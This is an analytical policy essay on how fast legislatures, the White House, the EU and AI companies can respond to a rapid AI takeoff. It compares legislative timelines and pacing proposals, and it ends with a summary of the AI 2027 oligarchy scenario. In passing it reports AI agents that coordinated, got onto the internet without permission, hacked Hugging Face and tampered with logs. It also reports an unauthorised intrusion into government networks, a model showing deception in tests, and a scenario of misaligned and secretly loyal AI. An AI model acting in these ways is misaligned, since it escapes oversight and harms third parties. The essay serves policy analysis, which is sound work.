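Major laws usually take years, while the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out. In the United States, a bill normally has to get through committees, both houses of Congress and the president, and most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster. Opponents can stop a bill at any of these stages, and courts can strike it down after it becomes law.

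Several of these obstacles were visible in the autumn of 2026. In mid-September, senators had three rival proposals: an AI kill switch, a ban on superintelligence and a broader safety bill. None had a date for a vote, according to *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that there was no consensus and that President Trump still opposed regulation. Two weeks later, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs as the only AI measure Congress could plausibly pass before the November elections.

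Disputes over jurisdiction can delay legislation even when lawmakers agree that it is needed. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* report that bipartisan efforts to regulate AI are gaining momentum, but that committees are fighting over jurisdiction. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a special Senate committee with the power to subpoena AI executives. This might get around the dispute, but the Senate would have to vote to create the committee.

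These obstacles also stop bad laws. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes the threat of a presidential veto because it could push a Congress inclined to regulate heavily towards lighter rules.

Even without Congress, states can pass their own laws, and a president can quickly tighten export controls or change federal contracts, as in *AI 2027*. A fast American response would therefore probably come from the president, with much less public debate than a law would get. Countries with fewer obstacles might adapt sooner. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a speculative history of the coming decades, high-trust countries with ministerial governments reform their civil services while American reforms get stuck in court, in the Senate and in procurement. But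 most of those countries have no leading AI company to regulate.

### Fear of losing to China

In September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". Anyone who believes that will think every month of delay helps China. Anthropic makes a more careful version of the argument in a policy paper about 2028. It says democracies must lead in AI because whoever leads can shape the rules. It also says democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and mainly need to avoid squandering it.

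As AI progress sped up, this fear would probably grow, and slowing down would look more dangerous even as the case for it became stronger. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, which would give its rivals a reason to threaten or attack it first.

But a lead can also give a country time to be cautious, since a country six months ahead can spend three of those months on safety and still be ahead. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* also disputes the premise. It describes as strange Amodei's wish to help the US government build new weapons technology because of Chinese repression when he concedes that the people most likely to suffer from that repression are Chinese.

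Amodei now argues that coordinated pacing could give developers time for safety work without the United States losing its lead. He thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. If the actual lead is closer to the two months in *AI 2027*, the United States couldn't get that much time by itself. It would need an agreement with China, which Amodei includes as a third step "to the extent this is possible".

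### Reliance on the companies

Regulators will often have to ask the company that built a new model how dangerous it is. Amodei has called AI companies a risk in their own right. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes an essay in which he notes that these companies control large data centres, have the greatest expertise in using the best models, and in some cases could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

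Amodei proposes that outside evaluators, such as METR, work permanently inside the companies, much as some bank supervisors work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose large fines. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and he also expects that an evaluator who earns a fifth as much for similar work will eventually apply for one. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's auditing of Enron before the energy company collapsed in scandal. Anthropic's job offer to a member of METR's team, who declined, shows how easily the problem can arise.

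Karpf believes Amodei's concern is sincere, but says Amodei consistently favours rules that give Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. A government in a hurry is especially likely to accept a company's draft rules because they are already written.

A rule can be good even if a company supports it. Amodei wants governments to require evaluators at every leading company, and says that some forms of coordination between competitors are legally difficult without government support. Karpf's objections are mostly reasons for the state to pay evaluators well and give them legal powers. Governments could also use their existing powers. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the agency could be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

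### Staff and tools inside government

Agencies that adopt AI slowly will find it harder to regulate companies that use it widely. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, found that private job advertisements were four times as likely as public ones to involve AI. The Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, which left little for the civilian agencies that would write and enforce most rules. Causes of the gap included a shortage of technical staff, convoluted procurement, old computer systems, and little reward for officials who tried something new.

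A constant delay also matters more when AI improves faster. If AI improved ten times faster than it does today, an agency that got new tools two years after the companies would be behind by as much progress as now takes 20 years.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that federal AI adoption had accelerated but remained concentrated in a handful of large agencies. It drew on agencies' lists of AI projects, job data and interviews with federal technologists.

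Vaintrob's bigger worry is that agencies will adopt AI slowly now, then rush in a crisis, when they have less time for testing and security. One proposal is to prepare emergency teams of AI experts the government could borrow. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *The AI Adoption Gap* objects that officials would still have to approve any outside solution, buy it and train people to use it, which might take as long as building their own. That is a good reason to finish the approvals and training before a crisis.

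A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted more in *The AI Adoption Gap* about the dangers of a government that depends on AI. One such danger, according to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, is that if AI replaces enough officials, nobody will be left to refuse or delay an unlawful order.

### The argument from slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments don't have to keep up with AI's capabilities. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish inventing an AI method from turning it into a product, getting people to use it, and reorganising work and law around it. Each stage has its own speed limit, so they expect AI to take decades to transform the economy and society, even if the technology improves quickly. For example, American air traffic control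 still relies on mid-20th-century technology, although the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious.

Their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argues that AI's benefits and risks arrive when people deploy it, so governments have many chances to shape the result and needn't worry so much about how fast companies develop it. They think this holds even if AI starts improving itself, because an AI can't remove limits in the outside world by redesigning itself. If they are right, a government that takes five years to pass a law might still be early.

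Narayanan and Kapoor have since paid more attention to self-improvement. In November 2026 they helped launch STABL, a research organisation that plans to test regularly whether AI can do open-ended AI research. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) still expect human and organisational change to set the pace, but they say institutions need serious reform. For example, clinical trials may well slow down AI-designed drugs, so Kapoor and his colleagues want people to ask how to make the trials faster.

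The argument is most convincing for jobs, medicine and economic growth, which depend on millions of people changing what they do. It is weaker for dangers that don't need many users. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, about 1,200 of its internal agents were supposed to complete cybersecurity tests separately. According to Chan and colleagues, the agents instead coordinated through a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents also tried to tamper with records of their actions.

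Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running 1,200 agents is already deployment, and that better containment would have stopped the agents. Their case for safety depends on the claim that people can control AI without aligning it, which they say doesn't seem "particularly hard". But they want governments to step in at deployment, and if internal use counts as deployment, some of that work would fall at the stage governments see least.

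Slow adoption can also help an attacker. Chan and colleagues point out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each person.

### Whether an accident or AI advice would speed up politics

The Hugging Face incident partly tests the hope that a visible accident would prompt governments to act. According to Sinha, safety became the main topic of AI debate in September because of the incident and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. McDaniel (2026) reported in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate. But by late November they still had no consensus bill.

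Amodei thinks the incident was easy to dismiss because it hurt no one and did little economic damage. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers, which could cost hundreds of billions of dollars. An accident like that would get a faster response. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the US took about six weeks to enact the Patriot Act, which expanded surveillance.

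A plan that depends on an accident to prompt regulation needs a lot of luck. The accident has to be bad enough to change minds, mild enough to leave institutions working, and early enough for new rules to matter. It should also involve the right danger, since a cyberattack may lead to better cybersecurity rules but none on who controls automated research.

AI could also help governments work faster. Vaintrob imagines tools that read what thousands of interested parties want from a law, look for compromises and check the draft against existing statutes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* expects superintelligent advisers to help, perhaps significantly, but notes that human thinking speed and institutional schedules would still limit good decision-making. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*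 who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. Faster advice would only partly overcome that slowness. Officials would also be asking AI systems whether to restrain AI, at a time when nobody could reliably check those systems' goals.

### Powers prepared in advance

Chan and colleagues, who want governments to prepare before an explosion starts, set out three priorities:

- Visibility: Companies would report standard indicators, such as the share of research contributions that AI makes and how fast algorithms improve. Independent evaluators might test models before staff use them, or work inside the companies.
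- Steering: Governments would prepare ways to limit how much capabilities can rise in a given period, to pause particular research jobs in a data centre, and to verify agreements with other countries. They could also fund safety research and tell rivals in advance how they would respond to a dangerous scale-up.
- Adaptation: Officials would write emergency plans for mass job losses, international crises and loss of control. They would bring AI into government safely, build medical defences against engineered diseases, and make sure citizens had AI tools good enough to detect and contest abuses by the state.

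A law could connect these measures with a trigger. For example, Congress could require that once AI makes most of a company's research contributions, outside evaluators test each new model before the company uses it internally. Legislators would argue about the threshold before the crisis, and the requirement would then take effect without another vote. Kwon and Casper suggest basing such triggers on what a model can do, what the company uses it for, or a pattern of incidents.

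Triggers can fail too. A company might train its models to score just below the threshold, and thresholds go out of date. Some current rules apply to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers can now improve a model by giving it more computing power when it answers. An agency that can update the threshold could keep it current, though companies would lobby the agency as well. If a trigger allows a president to act but doesn't require it, the president can still decide that acting is too risky because of China.

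The biggest difficulty is that today's legislature has to pass the law. Preparing early gives supporters more time to overcome the obstacles, but they have to do so before most voters feel any urgency.

### The costs of haste

A government can respond quickly and still make things worse. Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that rapid AI progress could push officials into restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce, although it might also prompt useful reforms. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would do real damage if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology. A review of their work in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, goes further, suggesting that safety laws aimed at human-level AI would be premature because they would target the wrong problems.

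Delay can also lead to deaths. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, writes that his father died of a disease that researchers learned to cure only a few years later. And some emergency powers are hard to take back. Officials used the Patriot Act to justify collecting Americans' phone records in bulk, and Congress did not end the practice until 2015.

Whether a government can reverse a measure matters a lot if the alarm turns out to be false. It can lift a reporting rule or a pause on one data centre's research without much lasting harm. Nationalising a company would be much harder to undo, and an attack on a rival's data centres couldn't be undone. Officials who haven't prepared smaller measures are more likely to resort to these drastic ones in a crisis.

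## How quickly governments and companies have acted so far

Binding rules for the most capable AI models have so far taken from one year to more than four years to go from first proposal to taking effect. The White House got a voluntary accord two to three months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. The table lists the main measures as they stood in early December 2026.

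| Measure | What prompted it | First proposal | Adoption | In force | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | A political promise in 2019 | April 2021 | May 2024 | August 2024, with duties starting in stages until August 2028 | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | The veto of a stricter bill in 2024 | January 2025 | September 2025 | January 2026 | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act | No single event | March 2025 | December 2025 | January 2027 | Yes |
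| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | AI agents breaking into outside systems | September 2026 | September 29, 2026 | First deadline December 31, 2026 | No |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Alarm about AI safety in 2026 | September 2026 | Not adopted | – | It would be |
| Anthropic's draft bill | The same alarm | Leaked in October 2026 | Not adopted | – | It would be |
| SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills | The same alarm | Current texts by December 2026 | Not adopted | – | They would be |
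| US–China incident hotline | Talks around a state visit | September 2026 | September 2026 | Being set up | It limits no one's AI |
| Manchester Compact | Fear that AI will soon improve itself | November 30, 2026 | Britain hopes for 2027 | – | Probably not |

### The European Union

Ursula von der Leyen promised AI legislation within her first 100 days as president of the European Commission. She took office in December 2019, and the Commission proposed the law more than 500 days later. The proposal sorted uses of AI by risk and had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT. Member states and the European Parliament added one during the negotiations. The law firm Cooley says the AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, 39 months after the proposal.

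Even then, companies had nothing to comply with for another six months. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, the first bans applied from February 2025 and the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine the makers of those models until August 2026. Companies like OpenAI thus had binding duties 51 months after the 2021 proposal and could be fined after 63. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a fairer starting point, since the proposal was about other kinds of AI. Measured from then, the EU took 32 months to impose duties and 44 to allow fines.

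The EU took 39 months to make the AI Act but only eight to amend it and postpone some of its rules. The Act's main requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, were due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the changes took effect on July 27, 2026, six days before that deadline. The rules for high-risk systems now start in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

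One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. The Commission asked Europe's standards bodies for them in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and published their first standard under the request in October 2026. The Commission has not yet asked for standards on general-purpose models. If it asked today and the first one took as long, companies would have it in 2030.

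The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, who thinks the Act regulates too much, also criticizes the changes. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), she calls them "more cosmetic than real" and says that the EU only gave itself more time.

The postponement matters less for a fast takeoff, because software that screens job applicants is unlikely to start an intelligence explosion and the duties for general-purpose models went ahead. Lawmakers can also add a rule to an existing law quickly, as they did when the Omnibus banned apps that make fake nude images of real people. The member states gave their final approval on June 29, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and the ban applied from December 2.

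### California and New York

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers to test their largest models for catastrophic risks and be able to shut them down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. In January 2025, Wiener introduced SB 53, which mostly requires companies to publish their safety procedures, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. It took effect on January 1, 2026, which was 12 months after Wiener introduced it and 23 months after he introduced SB 1047.

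New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months after its introduction. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, giving companies more than a year to prepare.

AI changed quickly in the meantime. Anthropic had supported state laws like SB 53, but in June 2026, five months after SB 53 took effect, it said that transparency alone was no longer sufficient. The law requires companies to describe what they do about catastrophic risk, and the reports it requires may be how a state first learns of a problem, but it gives California no power to stop a dangerous model.

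### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. As Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy leading models commit to four layers of control:

- Internal controls that monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training as well as after deployment. They should cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and keep models from hacking into other systems.
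- An internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether someone fixes the problems they find.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people.

The first layer applies during training, so it could help with models that companies use internally for months before release. But the accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the president with getting companies to take responsibility.

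The administration followed up fairly quickly. Its AI task force adopted a charter in mid-October, Gold (2026) reports in *White House's AI task force gets to work*. On December 3, the task force's chairs and company leaders agreed on the first deadlines, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which cites Semafor. The companies are to hire outside auditors by December 31, 93 days after the signing. Standards for internal controls and the board reviews follow in January, Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

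The Chinese news report *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (凤凰网, 2026) notes that the parties have not fully defined the "key areas" the controls must monitor, so auditors could start work before anyone has settled what to audit. The companies will also hire the auditors themselves, an arrangement Karpf warned about when he argued that monitoring inside a company fails without the threat of government fines.

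The US government may be taking a tougher approach. AiSeek's *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) reports that on October 9 the administration required AI companies to report security incidents, after an Anthropic model got into government networks without permission. This is weak evidence, because AiSeek publishes machine-written summaries and this one leaves the penalties unclear. If it is right, the government responded to an incident in its own networks by issuing a binding rule, ten days after signing a voluntary one.

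### Bills before Congress

Congress considered many AI proposals in 2026 but passed none of the broad safety bills. In June, Democratic Representative Lori Trahan and Republican Representative Jay Obernolte published a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September.

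Senators then tried to agree on a safety bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would have made AI companies legally responsible for taking reasonable care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws. Two days later, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) described the chance of action before the November elections as almost gone. On September 29, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks had stalled. Trump signed the accord the same day.

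Also in September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the most drastic proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) argues that the ban on precursor traits would cover existing systems. The bill has not become law. In November, Casar named a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement as a priority for the next Congress.

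Anthropic has been writing legislation too, and its position has shifted. In June it proposed a federal framework that would let the government block risky models. Companies would have to report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator within six months of the rules taking effect, according to The Decoder. Anthropic said then that Congress should override state laws only if the federal law was at least as strong. But in October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately. The bill would have required the government to show a court that a catastrophe was imminent before it could block a model. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

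By the end of November, Amodei was arguing that federal law should mainly set a minimum and that states should be free to go further. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with this and with Amodei's view that complying with a safety law shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits.

Three more serious bills were on the table by December 4. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare them:

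- **The SAFE AI Act**, a discussion draft and the only one with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before any use, including internal use. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a certain level of human oversight. In effect, it could ban fully automated AI research.
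- **The MONITOR Act** would require a licence before a company could release an advanced model.
- **The FRONTIER Act**, a revised bill from Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.

All three would let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Support for overriding state laws was common in June, so political positions have changed a lot in six months.

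The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a government would need in a fast takeoff, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after it passed. If the 17-month explosion described earlier began when the act passed, AI research would reach ten times its original pace a month before most of the act took effect. The Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders stopping a model would begin almost immediately, so the government could stop a company long before government evaluators were there to judge whether it should.

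### Agreements between governments

Diplomats have made less progress. In September 2026, around the time of a Chinese state visit, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the move in a footnote to his second essay. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Washington and Moscow took about ten months to get a hotline working. A hotline doesn't commit either side to slow AI development, but it can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, which matters if AI agents start breaking into foreign networks on their own.

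On November 30, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed going further with a "Manchester Compact" on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026), says Britain will pursue the compact as president of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. G20 leaders usually meet late in the year, and their declarations have no legal force. Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, which a parliamentary committee called for in September. British companies may therefore not face such a law until after an international agreement, which may never be reached.

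### Three laws that Congress passed in weeks

Congress can be quick in an emergency. The Patriot Act became law 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Justice Department had sent lawmakers a draft within about a week, and much of the text covered powers that investigators had wanted for years. Only one senator voted against it.

The bank rescue of 2008 was faster still. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked for $700 billion in a three-page proposal five days after the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. The House of Representatives rejected the rescue on September 29, and the Dow Jones index fell 777 points that day. Four days later the House passed a longer version. Treasury officials had already written a bank rescue plan in April, called "Break the Glass". The law also let Paulson change how he used the money. He had asked for it to buy bad mortgage assets, but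 within two weeks he was using it to buy shares in banks.

A legislature can respond quickly to an emergency it recognizes and still be late if the problem grows exponentially. In March 2020, Congress passed the CARES Act, which spent about $2 trillion on Covid relief, 14 days after Trump declared a national emergency. The Senate vote was 96–0. But the first American case had been confirmed on January 20, 67 days before Trump signed the law, and by the time he signed it the country had more than 100,000 confirmed cases.

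All three laws followed a disaster that everyone could see. They also relied on agencies that already knew how to do most of the work. The tax authority could send people money because it had their bank details. None of the laws required a powerful industry to stop its most valuable work. The Patriot Act gave the government more power, and the other two provided money.

A takeoff might cause a disaster, such as a huge cyberattack, or it might show little sign of trouble until late. Agencies also have no equivalent of the bank details the tax authority holds. A regulator can't yet measure what a company's internal models can do unless the company helps.

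The stock market would probably also discourage Congress from halting AI research, because shares in AI companies would fall. In 2008 it had the opposite effect, when stocks fell after Congress failed to act and members changed their votes. During a takeoff, lawmakers might find it easier to quickly pass a law that helped people who had lost their jobs but left the research alone, much as the CARES Act paid for the damage the virus did to the economy but didn't stop the virus from spreading.

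Congress now has draft text in the SAFE AI Act. If a crisis comes, members could copy its emergency powers provisions and vote on them within days, much as Paulson's staff could use a plan written in April. A bill could therefore be useful even if it fails in 2027.

### What the companies have delayed

Anthropic has gone further than most companies in announcing limits on itself. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", published on September 12, 2026, Amodei made one immediate commitment for the company, to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees. By the time he published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) on November 30, the evaluators had started work and he was ready to give numbers.

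Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to allow time to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident prompted the delay. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, wants a law that makes every leading company wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and lets an agency extend the wait.

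The AI Futures Project put these delays into its model of AI progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates how much later two milestones would arrive. Gould and Bostock (2026) use the group's latest takeoff model to estimate the effect on superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research (SAR) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (TED-AI) | Delay to superintelligence |
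|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 months | 126 days |
| 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 5 months | – |

Lifland gives one range for waits of 60 to 90 days, so the table shows the lower end of that range for 60 days and the upper end for 90. The figures are medians with a lot of uncertainty.

The six-week training delay has a much smaller effect. In Lifland's model, it postpones dangerous capabilities by two to three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during those six weeks with the same chips and AI assistants, so they will have better algorithms when pretraining starts. A wait between training a model and using it for research slows the loop in which each model helps develop the next. Because every model starts helping later, its successor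 also arrives later, and the delays accumulate.

Even so, a 60-day wait adds only about four months, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The same wait would matter more as progress sped up, and it would seriously slow research if a two-month-old model were far behind the newest one.

Lifland's estimate generously assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement. Amodei's proposal covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could try to avoid it by making many small upgrades and arguing that none was significant.

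The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) thinks the whole offer is hopeless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of recursive self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days before what he expects to be a catastrophe. That estimate is generous to Anthropic, because he assumes that nothing useful happens during the waits, while Gould and Bostock let research continue and get 37 days. His main objection is moral. He argues that a company should stop, whether or not its competitors do, if it believes it may be on course to destroy the world, and Amodei won't adopt even the 60-day wait unilaterally.

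Amodei answers that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first. In a passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, he calls six weeks "very substantial", since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That is a fair description of how far the delay may set Anthropic back, but it is little guide to how much time anyone else gains. The better argument for the six weeks is that Anthropic could use them to make its weights much harder to steal before it trains a model worth stealing. The delay could then be worth far more than two or three days.

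Lifland disagrees with Amodei about how much time is needed. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the United States can't slow down for that long without an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate that agreement.

OpenAI has also held back a model. It dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October because the model fell short in alignment tests, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The tests reportedly found more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. Giving up a planned launch was a real sacrifice, but OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so its customers waited about a month longer for a new model. Cancelling a release doesn't by itself slow research, because a company can still use its models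 internally.

OpenAI had been less careful before. Basu cites a *New York Times* investigation which found that its leaders had dismissed insiders' safety concerns months before its models started breaking into other organisations' computers. Companies may not be the first to act on the evidence, even though they see it before anyone else.

### How these times compare with a takeoff

The table below compares how long governments took to act in real cases with the lengths of two takeoffs. One is the 17-month example. The other lasts four years, roughly what the *AI 2027* forecast gives if a chip shortage keeps the speed-up below 30 times. Each percentage is the share of the takeoff that would be over by the time the government finished, if it started on the first day and took as long as it did in the real case.

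| Measure | Counted from | Counted to | Months | Share of 17 months | Share of four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank rescue (2008) | Lehman's bankruptcy | Signing | 0.6 | 3% | 1% |
| Patriot Act | September 11 attacks | Signing | 1.5 | 9% | 3% |
| CARES Act | First confirmed US case | Signing | 2.2 | 13% | 5% |
| White House accord | OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 | January 2027 deadlines | About 6.5 | 38% | 14% |
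| EU Digital Omnibus | Proposal | Entry into force | 8 | 48% | 17% |
| SB 53 | Introduction | Entry into force | 12 | 71% | 25% |
| SAFE AI Act, most measures | Enactment | Start of duties | 18 | 106% | 38% |
| RAISE Act | Introduction | Entry into force | 22 | 129% | 46% |
| SB 53, including the vetoed bill | Introduction of SB 1047 | Entry into force | 23 | 135% | 48% |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | Proposal of the AI Act | Start of duties | 51 | 300% | 106% |
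| EU AI Act in full | Proposal | Last duties start | 87 | 512% | 181% |

In the 17-month case, a legislature that worked as fast as California did on SB 53 would finish with five months to spare, but one that worked at New York's pace would finish too late. In the four-year case, both states would finish by about the halfway point, and the EU's duties for general-purpose models would take effect a few months too late.

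A mandatory wait could lengthen the takeoff and give laws more time to take effect. If a 60-day wait added the same 126 days to the 17-month example, the takeoff would last about 21 months. If Congress passed the SAFE AI Act on the first day, its main parts would then be in force for the last three months. The two models are too different for this to be more than an illustration, but it suggests that a modest delay can determine whether a law takes effect in time.

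The percentages measure time rather than progress. In the 17-month example, the software has gone through fewer than four of its nine doublings after 12 months, so a law that arrives then comes earlier in the software's progress than "71%" suggests. But the law has very little time to work, because the remaining doublings take about five months.

The comparison also makes governments look better than they should in other ways. No one will announce the first day of a takeoff, and these figures leave out any months officials spend arguing about whether it has begun. Apart from the SAFE AI Act, the table includes only measures that governments adopted or companies signed. The 11 bills waiting for the House floor have no completion time to include. A law may also do little once it is in force. SB 53 has applied for almost a year, and AI research has sped up in that time.

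This comparison is unfair to governments in one respect, because they don't have to start from nothing. California's law and the EU's duties for general-purpose models already apply, so the time it took to introduce them matters only as a guide to how long it might take to strengthen them. A president can also act without a new law. The Pentagon used existing powers against Anthropic in their dispute over military uses of Claude, and an order to stop one company's research could take less time than anything in the table.

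## How a fast takeoff could end in oligarchy

Powers that let a president act quickly can also give a few people control of AI. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, a president uses such powers and humanity survives, but a committee of 10 to 20 people ends up controlling the world's most powerful AI.

### The committee that controls superintelligence

After the 6–4 vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts the copies of Agent-4 off from their shared memory. Researchers then question the copies separately, and their contradictory answers give the company enough evidence to shut the model down. The slowdown lets DeepCent narrow the gap. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the President invokes the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He effectively closes the advanced AI projects of five American rivals and has most of their computing power sold to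 OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%.

The rivals' leaders accept this partly because they get a place in the merged project. The Oversight Committee now has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the President. When voters ask who controls the AI, the Vice President vaguely describes a group of national security experts and technocrats.

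Before anyone can control the AI, researchers have to learn how to give it the goals they want. They replace Agent-4 with Safer-1, a weaker model that is still misaligned but thinks in English, so people can read its plans. They find a training method that works by comparing its thoughts with the goals they intended, and each new model then helps check the next. The intended goals are written in a document called the Spec, so whoever can edit the Spec decides whom the AI obeys. The Spec is vague at first, but it seems to tell the AI to obey the company's leaders above anyone else.

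Some of the people in charge fantasise about making the AI secretly loyal to themselves. They hold back, partly because their allies might betray them and partly because the tools that reveal a misaligned AI's thoughts would also reveal a hidden loyalty. The committee instead agrees on two rules that protect its members from one another but don't protect anyone outside it: changing the Spec requires the whole committee's approval, and every member can read what the others ask the AI.

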